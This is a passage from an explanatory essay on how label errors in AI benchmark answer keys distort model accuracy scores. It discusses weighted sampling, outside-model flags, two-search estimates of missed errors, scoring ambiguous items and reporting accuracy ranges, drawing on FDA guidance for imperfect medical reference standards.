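The same arithmetic works for the benchmark with 25 shared errors. Suppose the panel checks all 100 disputed items and 200 of the 900 undisputed ones, and finds 25 wrong keys in the first group and 6 in the second. Each undisputed item in the sample stands for 4.5 items, so the 6 errors imply about 27 among all 900. Subtracting those from the resolved 925 gives the model an accuracy of 89.8%, close to the true 90%. But the panel must judge 300 items instead of 100, and with only 6 errors in the sample, the true figure could be roughly 87% to 91%.

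Without the weights, the estimated share of wrong keys would be 10% (31 errors among 300 checked items), but the weighted estimate is 5.2%. Berriche and colleagues likewise warn against mistaking the precision of their flags for the benchmarks' error rate. The confirmed errors are only about 0.5% of all 48,662 questions, and that is a minimum because nobody checked the unflagged questions.

Sampling doesn't make up for a poor panel. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that research is still needed on whether these modified designs remove enough of the bias.

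### Taking the flags from other models

To keep a ranking fair, the flags can come from a model that isn't being ranked. In the earlier example, if a third model supplies the flags and is also 90% accurate and independent of the others, the two ranked models both score 89.6%. This is slightly below their true accuracy because five wrong keys remain, but neither model has an advantage. Similarly, when medical researchers combine several imperfect tests into one standard, they leave out the test they are evaluating.

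The best models produce the best flags, but those models are usually the ones people want to rank. An outside model may also make the same mistakes as a ranked model from the same developer.

Another option is to check every item where any ranked model disagrees with the key. With two independent models, both scores are then almost exactly 90%, but the number of items to check rises from 140 to 230. With ten such models, it would rise to about 670 of the 1,000. Real models' disagreements overlap more, so the list would be shorter, but this check would still miss errors in the key that every model also makes.

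### Estimating what two searches both missed

Two separate searches for wrong keys can give an estimate of how many remain. Suppose a comparison of models leads to 40 confirmed errors, a review by subject experts leads to 30, and 24 are on both lists. The comparison of models caught 24 of the experts' 30, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all errors, then its 40 are 80% of the total, and the total is 50:

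estimated total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two searches together found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 errors, so about four remain. The earlier estimate of 157 wrong keys in the MMLU set uses the same reasoning.

As with MMLU, the estimate is too low if some errors are easier for both searches to find. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors are obvious and each search finds 90% of them, while 20 are subtle and each search finds 20%. Each list will then have about 31 errors, with 25 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 38. The two searches have already found 37 between them, so the estimate leaves only about one error to find, when there are actually 13.

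Using similar models for both searches makes this worse, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. Pairing methods that fail for different reasons helps. For example, a search based on model disagreement can be paired with a program that recomputes numerical answers, or with experts who work from the question alone. However, both searches have to cover the whole benchmark, and someone has to confirm every error on both lists.

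### Keeping "ambiguous" as a verdict

A panel that has to choose between the key and the model will turn some ambiguous items into label errors and others into model errors. Letting the panel mark items as ambiguous avoids this, but researchers must then decide how to score them. Suppose the panel reviews 140 disagreements from a 1,000-item test, upholds the key on 85, sides with the model on 35 and marks 20 as ambiguous. The model scores 89.5% if the ambiguous items count against it and 91.5% if they count in its favour.

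Discarding the 20 ambiguous items gives 91.3%, which favors the model because ambiguous items on which it happened to agree with the key stay in the benchmark and earn points. To treat both kinds of ambiguous item alike, the panel needs to use the same three verdicts for its control items.

The FDA similarly advises against dropping unclear results from medical tests, and suggests reporting performance twice, once counting them as positive and once as negative. The drawback is that this gives a range instead of a single number, and if two models' ranges overlap, it may be unclear which is better.

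Accuracy should also be reported as a range when nobody knows how many errors a model shares with the key. If 5% of the keys in a two-choice benchmark are wrong, a score of 86% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 81% to 91%. Obradović (2022) works out the narrowest possible limits of this kind for medical tests. Calculating them doesn't require rechecking disputed items, but it does require a reasonable estimate of the reference standard's error rate.

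All of these remedies except the range need a panel more trustworthy than the key, and for preference labels there may be no such panel. The second researchers in TASTE had much the same background as the people whose judgements became the labels. The FDA warns that poor agreement with an imperfect standard can mean the new test is either worse or better than the standard, and that no statistical method can determine which. It also says that a resolver adds little or nothing unless it is itself a trustworthy standard.

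In such cases, the FDA recommends calling the result "agreement" instead of accuracy and describing how the comparison standard was made. Similarly, the dental review treats experts' X-ray markings as an adequate reference for a system that claims to find what experts see, but not for one that claims to detect disease. By that standard, a TASTE score can show how well a model predicts the preferences of ten researchers, but not whether it would choose better research.
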